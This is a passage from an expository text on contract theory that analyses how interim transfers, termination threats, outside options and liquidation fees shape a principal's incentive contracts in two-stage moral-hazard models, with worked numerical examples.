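Zhang and Fang also compare the payments needed to induce the same plan under each contract, and find that their ratio can grow without limit. Suppose a client hires a contractor to lay a cable worth 20 once finished. The contractor chooses between two routes, and neither costs anything to choose.

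| Route | Clear ground | Rock | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

On clear ground, the contractor finishes at no cost. At rock, the contractor can either drill at a cost of 1 and finish, or give up. A blocked route fails whatever the contractor does. Taking the detour and drilling when necessary always finishes the cable and gives welfare of 20 − 0.5 = 19.5, compared with 18 for the direct route.

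Under a standard contract that pays *t* for a finished cable, the direct route gives the contractor 0.9*t* and the detour gives 0.5*t* + 0.5 × (*t* − 1) = *t* − 0.5. The detour is at least as good only if *t* ≥ 5, so the client pays 5 and keeps 15.

With a transfer, the client can lower *t* to 1, which is just enough to make drilling worthwhile. The direct route then gives the contractor 0.9 and the detour 0.5, so the contractor needs another 0.4 on average to take the detour. A transfer of 0.8 at rock provides this, because the contractor meets rock half the time. The expected payment is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the client keeps 18.6.

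This transfer rewards the contractor for reaching a worse state. Paying for clear ground would backfire, because the direct route gets there more often.

Let p and q be the chances of clear ground on the direct route and on the detour, and let c be the cost of drilling. The standard contract has to pay (1 − q)c/(1 − p), while the pay-halfway contract pays (1 + p − q)c on average. With q = 0.5 and c = 1, these payments are 50 and 1.49 at p = 0.99, and 500 and about 1.5 at p = 0.999. The ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as p approaches 1.

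But the client doesn't have to induce the detour. A client who pays nothing gets the direct route if the indifferent contractor does what the client prefers, and a tiny payment for a finished cable removes the need for that assumption. The best standard contract therefore earns 0.9 × 20 = 18, not 15, and the transfer adds only 0.6, or about 3 percent.

Xia describes the principal's problem in two steps, which go back to Grossman and Hart: the principal finds the cheapest way to induce each action, then picks the most profitable action to induce. The unbounded payment ratio concerns the cheapest way to induce one plan. If a finished cable is worth x, a client who pays nothing earns px, and no contract can earn more than x, so in this example the ratio of profits stays below 1/p. As p approaches 1, the payment ratio goes to infinity and the profit ratio goes to 1.

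The saving in payments raises the client's profit only if the client would have induced the detour anyway. With the original probabilities, this happens if the cable is worth at least 50. If it is worth 100, the client earns 95 under the standard contract, after paying 5, and 98.6 with the transfer, a gain of 3.6.

### A transfer or a later bonus?

The client could do even better by paying 1 for a finished cable only if the contractor hit rock. This payment exactly covers the cost of drilling. The contractor then expects zero from either route and takes the detour. The client pays 0.5 on average and keeps 19.5, the entire welfare. As with the student whose presentation depended on luck, the gain comes from making the payment for success depend on the intermediate state, which a pay-halfway contract does not allow.

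*Interim Performance Evaluation in Contract Design* (Chen and Chiu, 2011) studies a two-stage project in which the contract sets a flat payment and a success bonus for each result of an interim evaluation. It shows that the principal can drop the flat payments without losing anything. For the student, a bonus of 2 for a successful program after a pass has the same effect as a transfer of 2, because a program that has passed always succeeds.

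If the evaluation is unreliable, the later bonus costs less than the transfer. Suppose the teacher now sees only a grade, which is a pass for 80 percent of good early versions and 30 percent of bad ones, while the student knows which kind it is. A student who works passes with probability 0.75 and one who coasts with probability 0.3, so a transfer for passing would have to be 1.8/0.45 = 4. It would cost the teacher 3 on average and leave a profit of 1.55, less than under the best standard contract. The teacher could instead pay a bonus only if the student passes and the program also succeeds. A student who works earns this bonus with probability 0.723 and one who coasts with probability 0.03, so a bonus of about 2.60 is enough, and the teacher's profit is 2.67.

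Early payment has an advantage if the parties are still learning whether the project can work. In Wolf's *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (2018), a project needs two successes in a row, and a slow first success makes the principal more pessimistic about the second. An agent can exploit this by secretly working less at the start. The principal then blames the project for the delay and offers a larger bonus for the second stage, while the agent knows that the project's prospects are better than they look. The agent gains more from this deception when the second stage is worth more to the agent. A bonus paid at the first success is worth the same whatever anyone believes about the project, so it doesn't add to the temptation. Wolf's best contract rewards a quick first success only with more time for the second stage. The later the first success comes, the larger the share of the reward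 that is paid as an immediate bonus.

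## How does the risk of termination change the first action?

Besides using a transfer to make a good state better for the agent, a principal can make a bad state worse by ending the project there, which requires no payment or fine. The agent's calculation includes q(s), the chance that the project stops at state s. This risk encourages early work if it applies only to the state that idleness leads to, but discourages early work if it applies equally to every state.

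### A threat and a hazard

The student who writes a program for a teacher works before the presentation when

0.9 × [(1 − q(pass)) × U(pass) − (1 − q(fail)) × U(fail)] ≥ 1.8.

If the payment for success, *t*, is below 20/7, the student coasts after the presentation, so U(pass) = *t* and U(fail) = 0.1*t*. The condition then becomes

*t* ≥ 2 / (0.9 − q(pass) + 0.1 × q(fail)).

| Chance of stopping after a pass | Chance of stopping after a fail | Smallest payment that gets early work |
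|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.22 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.11 |
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.47 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.78 |

The first row is the best standard contract, which has a payment of 20/9. If the teacher ends the project after every failed presentation, the payment drops to 2. A student who coasts at the start always fails the presentation, so coasting is now worth nothing instead of 0.22, and the teacher no longer has to match that amount. The teacher earns 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 2.70, compared with 2.53 under the standard contract. The gain of 0.17 is the 0.22 of rent that the student used to keep, minus 0.05 for programs that would have worked despite a failed presentation.

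The calculation assumes that the teacher will stop after a fail, even though letting the student carry on would give the teacher an expected payoff of 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. It also assumes that the student then leaves with nothing. A severance payment of *z* after a fail would raise the necessary payment for success to 2 + *z*.

Now suppose the teacher makes no threat, but there is a 10% chance that the university will cancel the course after the presentation, whatever the result. This lowers the values of a pass and a fail by 10% each, so the gap between them also shrinks by 10%. The cost of early work stays at 1.8 because the student bears it before learning whether the course will be cancelled. The payment must therefore rise to 2.22/0.9, or about 2.47. The risk after a pass matters far more than the risk after a fail, because a pass is worth ten times as much to the student.

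When the risk of cancellation is large, the payment needed to encourage early work rises more than proportionally, because extra pay above 20/7 encourages early work much less. The required payment passes 20/7 when the risk exceeds 2/9. At a risk of one in three, the teacher would have to pay 5 for success, which is the entire reward.

An equal risk of termination changes the first action here only because early work has a cost. The contractor who chose between two cable routes that cost nothing would choose the same route under any risk that was equal for clear ground, rock and blocked ground, because the risk would reduce the value of both routes by the same factor.

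### Why a transfer on arrival is immune

A teacher who pays 2 for a pass on the day of the presentation doesn't need to change anything when the course might be cancelled. The student is paid before any cancellation, so the gain from early work is 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0 whether the risk is zero or one in three.

The timing has to be exact. In Zhang and Fang's formula, and in the one for V(i) given earlier, the agent collects the transfer only if the project continues. A student on those terms would need 2/0.9, or about 2.22, for a pass. For a transfer that comes first, the formula is

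V(i) = Σₛ F(i,s) × [b(s) + (1 − q(s)) × U(s)] − c(i).

If both parties agree about the risk, the immunity saves the teacher nothing on average. A payment of 2.47 that the teacher makes 10% less often has the same expected cost, 2.02, as a payment of 2.22. The teacher's profit falls from 2.53 to 2.07 only because a tenth of the programs are terminated, and it falls by the same amount under the contract with the transfer.

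If the student fears termination but the teacher knows there is no risk of it, the teacher has to promise 2.47 and pay it every time, which lowers the profit to 2.30. If the teacher doesn't know about the fear and offers 20/9, the student coasts and the profit drops to 0.28. The transfer avoids both problems.

### The worker and the interim evaluation

The risk of termination lowers the payment needed to get the student to work early. In Zhang and Fang's second example, no standard contract can profitably induce early work, but a contract with termination can. An employer gets 10 if a worker completes a task and nothing otherwise, and an interim evaluation finds that the task is going either well or badly. The paper's printed table swaps the final actions for these two states, so the figures below follow the text.

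| When | Choice | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evaluation | work | 8 | "well" with probability 0.99, otherwise "bad" |
| | coast | 0 | "bad" for certain |
| After "well" | work | 1 | the task succeeds for certain |
| | coast | 0 | the task succeeds for certain |
| After "bad" | work | 4 | the task succeeds with probability 0.6 |
| | coast | 0 | the task succeeds with probability 0.1 |

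Backward induction starts with the later action. After "well", the worker always coasts and expects *t*. After "bad", the worker coasts if *t* is below 8 and works if it is above, because work adds 0.5 to the chance of success and costs 4. Early work costs 8 and raises the chance of "well" by 0.99, so to justify early work, "well" must be worth at least 8.08 more to the worker than "bad". If the worker coasts after "bad", the difference is 0.9*t*, which reaches 8.08 at a payment of 8.98. But that payment is above 8, so the worker would work after "bad". The difference is then 0.4*t* + 4, which reaches 8.08 at a payment of 10.20, more than the task is worth.

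The employer therefore gives up on early work. The best standard contract pays 8, and the worker coasts until the evaluation, then tries to save the task. The employer earns 0.6 × (10 − 8) = 1.2, slightly more than the 1.0 from paying nothing. The worker earns 0.6 × 8 − 4 = 0.8.

If the employer ends the task at "bad", a worker who coasts gets nothing, and the payment only has to satisfy 0.99*t* ≥ 8. The employer pays 8.08 and earns 0.99 × 10 − 8 = 1.9. Zhang and Fang set the payment at 8.2 in their version, so the worker strictly prefers working to coasting and the employer earns about 1.8.

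With a payment of 8.2, it's easy to see what the threat does:

| Worker's initial action | Expected gain without termination | Expected gain if the task ends at "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| work | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| coast | 0.920 | 0 |

Termination has little effect on a worker who works early, because that worker reaches "bad" only one time in a hundred, but it eliminates the whole payoff a coasting worker was counting on.

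The risk of termination lowers total welfare in this example. The best plan is to coast at first and then work hard after "bad", which creates 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2.0, and the worker follows it under the standard contract. Under termination, the worker follows a different plan that creates only 1.9. The employer still prefers termination because the worker's share falls from 0.8 to zero.

The employer earns slightly more with a transfer than with termination. Paying 8.08 after a "well" evaluation and nothing for success also gets the worker to work early, and it leaves the worker no rent. After a rare "bad" evaluation, the task continues, and the coasting worker still has a one-in-ten chance of finishing it. That adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01, so the employer earns 1.91.

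### Dismissal and refused credit as incentives

Economists had studied threats of this kind long before the two-stage model. For example, *Incentive effects of terminations* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1983) applies the idea to credit and labor markets. In its credit model, a borrower takes out loans in two periods and chooses an investment whose riskiness the lender can't see. The lender does see whether the borrower defaults on the first loan, and can make the second loan depend on that.

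Suppose a safe investment succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the borrower 2 after repayment, while a risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and leaves 4. Backward induction starts with the second period, where the borrower takes the risky investment because it is worth 2.0 on average and the safe one 1.8. If the lender will make the second loan even after a default, the borrower takes the risky investment in the first period too. If the lender refuses a second loan after a default, the safe investment is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 3.6 in the first period and the risky one 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.0, so the borrower chooses the safe investment. The threat works only in the first period because there is no later loan to refuse in the second.

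The policy also hurts borrowers who did nothing wrong. In Stiglitz and Weiss's model, a borrower with a run of bad luck can end up with worse terms than borrowers whose investments are clearly worse. Similarly, the student can be punished even after working, because the presentation still fails one time in ten. The lender has to base its punishment on outcomes because it can't see the borrower's choice.

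Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) apply similar reasoning to wages. The threat of losing a job disciplines a worker only if the job is better than what would follow it, so firms that suffer most when workers shirk offer higher wages than other firms. In the two-stage model, the continuation value U(s) corresponds to the job's advantage over the alternative. Ending the project takes away U(s), so the threat has no effect if U(s) is zero.

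Investors can also threaten to stop funding a whole firm. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, show that investors who commit to stop funding a firm after poor performance reduce the incentive problem with its managers. They also show that this commitment gives the firm's rivals a reason to cause poor performance, in the hope of driving it out of the market.

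Suppose someone who can interfere with the presentation gains if the student's program never works. Under the contract with termination, a fail ends the program for certain. Under the best standard contract, the program still succeeds one time in ten after a fail. If the teacher pays 20/7 for success, that chance rises to 0.8, because the student will try to rescue the program. The contract that best discourages idleness before the presentation therefore also best rewards sabotage. Bolton and Scharfstein's optimal contract reduces exposure to rivals but gives the managers weaker incentives.

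Spear and Wang (2005), in *When to Fire a CEO*, study a longer relationship in which the firm can replace the agent from the labor market. Earlier dynamic models had assumed that the two parties would stay together forever. The firm fires the agent after a series of bad results, when the agent has become too poor to punish effectively, and forces the agent out after a series of good results, when the agent has become too expensive to motivate. Only the firing resembles ending a project at "fail". The two-stage model has no exit after success. Its agent is risk neutral, and an extra unit of pay motivates a rich agent as much as a poor one.

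An agent whose continuation value equals its outside option has nothing left to lose, so the firm can't punish it further. The firm can fire the agent or suspend it temporarily, without work or pay. Grochulski and Zhang (2023) compare these options in *Termination as an incentive device*. If the outside option is positive, a suspended agent's total prospects must still match it even though the agent earns nothing today, so its future prospects must improve as the suspension goes on. After a while the agent has something to lose again, and the firm can return to normal incentives.

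In Grochulski and Zhang's model, suspension beats termination when the firm's outside option is low and the agent's is moderate. The agent's stake takes too long to rebuild if the agent's outside option is close to zero, and the firm earns too little from the relationship to justify the wait if that option is high. Grochulski and Zhang predict suspensions in mid-level skilled jobs and firings at the bottom and top of the skill range. Suspension can take the form of a dull assignment, such as a heavy teaching load for a professor whose research has stalled. A project with a single checkpoint cannot use suspension, because the agent would have no later stage to return to.

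It is less clear how strong an incentive the threat of dismissal is in practice. Grochulski and Zhang note that research on executive pay has found it to be a minor source of incentives for chief executives, which would fit with their good alternatives. Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, estimates a model in which replacing a chief executive is costly. The cost weakens the threat of dismissal, and firms make up for it with more performance pay. The estimates imply that removing the cost would lower average pay by 9.1%, though the effect varies with the quality of the executive. That number doesn't isolate the effect of the threat, since firms in the model also replace executives who they learn are not very good. But the direction agrees with the student example, where the threat lowers the teacher's expected payment from 2.02 to 1.80.

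### How much termination can gain

The gains in the student and worker examples are modest in absolute terms. Zhang and Fang prove two theorems about how large such gains can be relative to the profit from the best standard contract.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers the deterministic first stage and reuses the example from their theorem on transfers. In that example, going to state C costs 111,110 and creates welfare of 5, going to A or B is free, and a standard contract earns the principal only about 1.11.

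Suppose the principal ends the project at A and B and promises a payment for success with an expected value of 111,110 to an agent at C. The agent expects to earn nothing at A or B and exactly covers its cost at C, so it goes to C and the principal keeps all 5. Without termination, an agent offered the same payment would go to B, choose the more expensive final action there and expect to gain about 3.50. In the general version of the example, termination multiplies the profit by a factor of order N₁ × N₂, as a transfer does.

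Theorem 5.2 covers the stochastic first stage, where luck alone decides the intermediate state and transfers are useless. Termination can still multiply the profit by a factor of order S × N₂ by making a payment affordable.

A small version has four equally likely states:

| State | Final actions with a cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | cost 10, expected reward 11 | 1 |
| | cost 110, expected reward 112 | 2 |
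| B | cost 1,110, expected reward 1,111 | 1 |
| | cost 11,110, expected reward 11,112 | 2 |
| Dead end 1 | none | 0 |
| Dead end 2 | none | 0 |

The agent can also do nothing in any state, at no cost and for no reward. As in the earlier example, costs rise about tenfold from one action to the next, so paying only for success is a poor way to induce the costlier actions. The best standard contract achieves about 0.28 on average.

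Suppose the more expensive action in A has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a red stain, and the more expensive action in B has the same chance of producing a blue one. The stains are worth nothing to the principal, but they are evidence of effort. The principal can promise 110 million for a red stain and 11.11 billion for a blue one. The expected value of each promise equals the cost of the action, so the agent takes the more expensive action in both states and earns no rent. The principal's profit would be 2 in each of these two states, or 1 on average over all four.

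Dead end 1 always produces a red stain and dead end 2 a blue one, so under a standard contract the principal would owe 110 million a quarter of the time and get nothing in return. Ending the project at the dead ends removes that liability and raises the principal's earnings from 0.28 to 1.

The welfare steps in the table restart at 1 in state B. In Zhang and Fang's appendix, they continue from one state to the next, which would let a standard contract earn considerable profit from the lowest-cost action in the last state. With the restart, the profit ratio has the order stated in the theorem.

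Nobody would sign this contract, because it needs an agent who cares only about average pay, even when almost all of it comes from a one-in-a-million prize, and a principal who can pay out billions on a project worth thousands. In practice, termination helps with luck when some states would cost the principal more than they bring in. Otherwise it can hurt. In the variant of the student example where luck alone decides the presentation, the teacher earns 3.2 by paying nothing and letting every program run. Ending the project after a fail would cut that to 0.6 × 5 = 3.0.

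### When a transfer does better

Termination uses more of the information in the intermediate state than a transfer does, but it doesn't always earn the principal more. Zhang and Fang prove this in Theorem 6.1 with the cable example, where a transfer at rock got the contractor to take the detour and left the client with 18.6.

The client can use termination to steer the contractor to the detour only by making the direct route less attractive. Ending the project at a blockage has no effect, because a blocked cable earns the contractor nothing anyway. Ending it on clear ground works, and a payment of 1 is then enough for the detour, but the client loses half of the cables and makes only 0.5 × (20 − 1) = 9.5. The client makes a higher profit of 18 by never terminating, paying nothing and accepting the direct route.

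Termination can only lower a state's value to the agent, so it can discourage the agent from trying to reach a state but can't encourage it to. In the cable example, rock is the state that indicates the better plan, and the best state on the map is the only one where the client could threaten termination.

A transfer also has a weakness when the agent still has work to do after reaching the good state. Suppose, in the student example, that coasting after a pass leads to success only half the time, so the teacher must pay at least 2 for success whatever the transfer. Students who coasted, failed the presentation and then got lucky also receive this payment. With transfers allowed, the teacher can earn at most 1.71. If the teacher instead ends the project after a fail and pays 3 for success, that single payment makes the student work both before and after the presentation, because a student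 who coasts and fails can no longer earn it. The teacher then earns 0.9 × (5 − 3) = 1.80.

In the original versions of both examples, the agent has no action left to take after a good state, so the transfer does better than termination by the value of the projects that termination would have stopped.

| Example | Contract | What the principal pays | Agent's plan | Welfare | Agent's rent | Principal's profit |
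|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | standard | 2.22 for success | work, then coast | 2.75 | 0.22 | 2.53 |
| Student | pay-halfway | 2 for a pass | work, then coast | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Student | terminate-halfway, ends at "fail" | 2 for success | work, then coast | 2.70 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Worker | standard | 8 for success | coast, then work | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Worker | pay-halfway | 8.08 for "well" | work, then coast | 1.91 | 0 | 1.91 |
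| Worker | terminate-halfway, ends at "bad" | 8.08 for success | work, then coast | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |

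## When will the agent accept the contract, and when will it leave?

The comparisons so far assume that the agent can earn nothing elsewhere. Under that assumption, the student will sign a contract with an expected gain of zero and will never leave after signing. If the student can earn something elsewhere, the teacher has to offer enough for the student to sign, and may have to offer enough again at the presentation for the student to stay.

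### Why a null action settles the matter at zero

As in the one-stage case, a two-stage contract with non-negative payments always satisfies individual rationality (IR), because the agent can sign, take the null action at both stages and lose nothing.

Dütting and colleagues interpret the zero-cost action as the agent's way of opting out. Yılmaz and colleagues similarly add a "terminate" action, with no reward and no cost, at every step of a multi-step contract. An agent that picks it is in effect rejecting the contract for that step. In both models, the agent gets zero if it refuses. If it could earn 0.3 elsewhere, a guarantee of zero would not be enough to make it accept, and IR would become a separate constraint.

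### A student with another offer

Suppose the student has another offer worth *w* and loses it by signing. The offer is gone by the time the student chooses how hard to work, so it doesn't affect what the student does under the contract. It only sets the minimum total value the student must expect from the contract to sign.

| Outside option *w* | Standard contract | Pay-halfway contract | Project ends at "fail" |
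|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| 0.1 | 2.53 | 2.65 | 2.60 |
| 0.2 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| 2/9 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.48 |
| 0.3 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.40 |

A small *w* doesn't change the teacher's profit from the standard contract, because the student already expects a rent of 2/9 from it. The pay-halfway contract leaves the student no rent, so the teacher has to raise the student's expected pay by the full *w*. At *w* = 0.1, raising the transfer for a pass from 2 to 2.11 is enough, and the teacher's profit drops from 2.75 to 2.65.

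Once *w* reaches 2/9, the transfer no longer has an advantage, because the student must now receive as much as the rent it removed. Both contracts lead to the same plan, with a welfare of 2.75, and the teacher keeps 2.75 − *w*. At *w* = 0.3, the teacher can achieve this with a single payment of 2.31 for success.

Ending the project at "fail" does worse, because the teacher still loses the 0.05 from programs that would have worked after a failed presentation. That loss was worth accepting when it saved 0.22 of rent, but it no longer is once *w* is above about 0.17.

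A large outside option can lead to more effort. At a payment of 20/7, the student tries to rescue the program after a fail and expects to gain 0.8. The teacher then earns 2.10, which is less than the cheaper plan earns when the student's outside option is small. But when the outside option is worth 0.65, the teacher's profit from the cheaper plan also falls to 2.10. Above 0.65, the teacher prefers to pay 20/7 and get the rescue effort too.

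Under the standard contract, the teacher's profit depends on whether signing rules out the student's other offer. Suppose the offer is a weekend job worth 0.1 that the student can still do while coasting, but not while working on the program before the presentation. The effective cost of early work is then 1.9, so the teacher has to pay 2.35 for success and profit falls to 2.42. Profit doesn't fall if signing rules out the job. With a transfer for passing, it is 2.65 in both cases.

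The teacher may also have another project available. If it would earn the teacher 2.8, the teacher won't hire a student with no other offer, since no contract without fines earns the teacher more than 2.75. Together they could have created 2.9, so hidden action and limited liability prevent a deal that would have benefited both.

### Leaving at the presentation

Now let the student leave after the presentation. At each state, the student compares the continuation value U(s) with the value of leaving, L(s), and takes the larger. If any transfer arrives before the student decides, the value of an initial action becomes

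V(i) = Σₛ F(i,s) × [b(s) + max(U(s), L(s))] − c(i).

Suppose leaving is worth 0.2 to the student at either state, and the program fails if the student leaves. Under the best pay-halfway contract, the teacher pays 2 for a pass and nothing later. After passing, the student gets 0 from staying and 0.2 from leaving, and so leaves. Early work is still worth 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 1.8 = 0.2, the same as coasting, so a student who breaks ties in the teacher's favor works hard early. The teacher pays 1.8 on average, and the program fails.

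The teacher can fix this by adding 0.2 to every final payment, whether the student succeeds or fails. Staying is then worth 0.2 in both states, which matches the outside offer. The addition doesn't affect the student's choice between working and coasting, because the student gets it either way. The teacher's profit is 2.75 − 0.2 = 2.55.

The profit is the same as in the row for *w* = 0.2 in the table above, but the teacher has to make the payment later. If the student could only refuse at the start, the teacher could include the extra 0.2 in the transfer for a pass. Here a student who received the extra 0.2 at the presentation would still leave.

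The standard contract needs no change. At a payment of 20/9, the contract is worth 0.22 to the student after a fail and 2.22 after a pass, so the student stays in both states and the teacher still earns 2.53. Paying only at the end gives the student a reason to stay, which removes nearly all of the transfer's advantage.

In *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2022), this condition applies at every state of a multi-step process. The principal chooses all the actions, and the agent can only stay or leave. The agent leaves as soon as its expected gain from then on falls below the value of its best alternative, minus any cost of leaving. The paper's example is a cable company that offers new customers a discount and charges them a fee for leaving early. A higher fee discourages customers from leaving but also makes them less willing to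 sign up.

These constraints also complicate the principal's planning. For example, two equally likely routes may lead to the same state, where the principal can either take 1 for itself or give 1 to the agent. One route costs the agent 1, so an agent facing it will leave unless it expects to receive the 1 at the end. An agent on the free route will stay regardless. The best policy rewards only agents who came by the costly route, which earns the principal 1/2 on average. If the principal's choice can depend only on the current state, it must reward everyone and earns nothing.

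So the principal can't simply find its best action at the last state and then work backwards, because what it promises to do at the last state also keeps the agent from leaving earlier. The agent can still work backwards as before.

### After the outcome

IR can also apply after the outcome, with two possible meanings. If the agent considers only what is still to come, limited liability is enough, because the remaining payment is never negative. If the agent also counts the effort already spent, the condition is much harder to satisfy. Under the standard contract, a student who works, fails the presentation and then fails to finish the program ends up with −1.8, which happens 9 percent of the time.

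| When IR must hold | What the student compares | Teacher's best profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | expected gain from the whole plan, against 0.2 | 2.55 |
| At the presentation | expected gain from there onwards, against 0.2 | 2.55 |
| After the outcome | final payment minus all costs, against 0 | 0.95 |

The teacher has to pay at least 1.8 even when everything fails, so that a working student never loses. The teacher can't distinguish a student who coasted and failed from one who worked and failed, so both collect the 1.8. The teacher must still pay 2 more for a pass than for a fail, so the expected payment is 3.6 and the profit is 4.55 − 3.6 = 0.95.

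The agent can also leave after the outcome if the relationship was meant to continue. In *Essays in Information Economics* (Withers, 2018), a worker whose project succeeds receives an outside offer, and the employer can match it or pay to replace the worker. The prospect of this offer may be enough to make the worker try hard without a bonus. Withers calls such a worker self-motivated.

The employer may not want that. Suppose effort costs the worker 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, and a success brings an outside offer worth 3. The offer alone makes effort worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the worker, who therefore works hard for no pay. But if a success is worth only 1 more to the employer than a failure, and replacing the worker costs 2.5, the employer loses money whenever a success leads the worker to leave. Suppose also that the skills gained through effort are worth 0.2 to the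 employer if the worker stays. The employer can then raise its profit by 0.26 by paying the worker 0.5 for *failure*, which is just enough to make coasting worthwhile.

### When hard work makes leaving more attractive

In the student example, the value of leaving didn't depend on earlier effort. For an engineer or scientist it often does, because the work teaches skills that other firms want. Englmaier, Muehlheusser and Roider (2012) study this case in *Optimal Incentive Contracts under Moral Hazard*.

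The agent chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a cost of *e*²/2, and the project goes well with probability *e*. The agent then learns how the project is going and decides whether to stay. If the agent leaves, the principal gets nothing and the agent gets λ*e*, where λ measures how much of the effort is useful elsewhere. Even a bad project is worth more than λ, so leaving is always wasteful. The principal commits to one payment for a good result and another for a bad one.

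The agent stays if the payment for the current state is at least λ*e*. Past effort therefore matters at the intermediate state, unlike in the basic two-stage model, so the agent has to plan its effort and exit together. An agent that intends to leave works harder at the start to make leaving more valuable.

Suppose λ = 1, a bad project is worth 2 and a good one is worth 2.2. An agent who chooses full effort and then leaves gets 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so the principal has to offer at least that much to get the agent to stay.

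| | Agent can't leave | Agent can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for a bad / good project | 0 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
| Effort | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Principal's profit | 2.010 | 1.520 |
| Agent's gain | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| Welfare | 2.015 | 2.020 |

The efficient effort is 0.2, and the principal gets it only if the agent is free to leave. If the agent cannot leave, more effort means a larger rent for the agent, so the principal settles for an effort of 0.1. If the agent can leave, the agent must receive 0.5 whatever effort the principal asks for. The principal keeps the rest, so it chooses the effort that maximizes total surplus.

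The welfare gain is tiny compared with the amount transferred from the principal to the agent, and it depends on effort making little difference to the project. With λ = 1, the result holds only if a good project is worth at most 0.27 more than a bad one. For gaps between 0.27 and 1.27, the best contract that always keeps the agent has the same payments throughout, and effort stays at 0.27. For larger gaps, effort rises again but remains below the effort the principal would get from an agent who couldn't leave.

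When the gap is very large, the principal may prefer to let the agent go after a bad result. Suppose a bad project is worth 1.1 and a good one 4. To keep the agent after either result, the principal must pay 1 for a bad result and 2 for a good one, which gets full effort and a profit of 2. If the principal pays nothing for a bad result and 1.5 for a good one, the agent chooses an effort of 0.83 and leaves if the project goes badly. The profit rises to 2.08 because the prospect of leaving with useful skills helps motivate the agent.

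Englmaier and colleagues compare this to the "up-or-out" policies of law and consulting firms, where employees who aren't promoted must leave. They also find that a better outside option can hurt the agent under such a contract. If λ rises from 1 to 1.05 in this example, the principal lowers the payment for a good result, and the agent's expected gain drops from 1.04 to 1.03.

The principal and agent would have reason to renegotiate this contract. When the project goes badly, the agent is about to leave for 0.83 while the project is worth 1.1, so both gain if the principal offers the agent something in between to stay. If the principal can't commit to refusing such a deal, we need to consider only contracts that keep the agent on in both states. The results about efficient effort and unchanging payments still apply because they hold for those contracts.

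If the outside option doesn't depend on effort, the complications disappear. The principal adds the outside option's value to both payments, and the agent chooses the same effort as before, as the student did when the teacher added 0.2 to every final payment.

Employers sometimes use non-compete clauses to try to prevent workers from leaving. Courts often hesitate to enforce these clauses, and California doesn't enforce them at all. Englmaier and colleagues see support for this reluctance in the cases where freedom to leave produces efficient effort. Their model supports it less when effort matters a lot, because freedom to leave then lowers effort.

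### When the principal finds something better

The principal's alternatives can also change during the project. If a teacher can gain *v* by passing a failed student's program to an assistant, ending the project at "fail" earns the teacher 2.70 + 0.1*v*. This beats the best pay-halfway contract when *v* is above 0.5, the value of the student's own one-in-ten chance.

In that case, the threat of termination also encourages the student to work early. But a principal may want to cancel for reasons unrelated to the agent's effort. *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026) studies a principal who privately learns the value of another opportunity after the agent's effort is sunk but before the project produces anything. The contract sets payments for success and failure, and a liquidation fee *z* that the principal pays the agent if the principal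 cancels.

The principal cancels if the opportunity minus the fee is worth more than the project minus the agent's expected pay. Let φ be the chance that the project continues, and suppose effort costs ψ and raises the chance of success by Δ. With a bonus *B* for success, the agent works if

φ × Δ × *B* ≥ ψ.

The fee isn't in this condition because the agent receives it after a cancellation whether or not the agent worked. It affects effort only indirectly, by making the principal less likely to cancel. A severance payment after a failed presentation is different because a student who doesn't work is more likely to fail and collect it.

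Without a fee, a greater risk of cancellation means that the agent needs a larger bonus. A larger bonus makes the project less valuable to the principal, who then cancels more often, which raises the required bonus further.

Suppose success is worth 12.5, effort costs 2.8, and the probability of success is 0.8 with effort and 0.1 without it. The value of the other opportunity is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5.

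| Contract | Fee | Chance that the project continues | Bonus for success | Principal's profit | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal can't cancel | – | 100% | 4.00 | 6.80 | 0.40 |
| Principal can cancel freely | 0 | 62% | 6.45 | 6.74 | 0.40 |
| Principal's best choice | 2.05 | 80% | 5.00 | 7.00 | 0.81 |
| Minimum fee set by law | 3.70 | 86% | 4.63 | 6.98 | 0.90 |
| Both parties see the opportunity | 0 | 86% | 4.63 | 7.48 | 0.40 |

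Although no law requires a fee, the principal chooses to pay one because it makes the promise to continue credible. If the principal offered a bonus of 5 without a fee, the project would continue only 70 percent of the time. The bonus would add 0.70 × 0.7 × 5 = 2.45 to the agent's expected pay, which is less than the 2.8 cost of effort, so the agent would coast.

The fee also raises the agent's rent from 0.40 to 0.81. The agent therefore gains from information that only the principal has, which is unusual. The principal can't prove what the opportunity is worth, so the contract can't require the project to continue when that would be efficient. Instead, the principal has to pay to restrain its own later choice, and the agent receives the payment.

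Bozzoli and Pommey find that the agent gets less protection on more valuable projects. The principal already has a good reason to continue a valuable project, so a smaller fee is enough. In this example, with the agent's incentive problem held fixed, the best fee is 12.05 minus the project's expected value. The expected value here is 10, so the fee is 2.05. If the expected value is above 12.05, the fee is zero and the principal can cancel at will.

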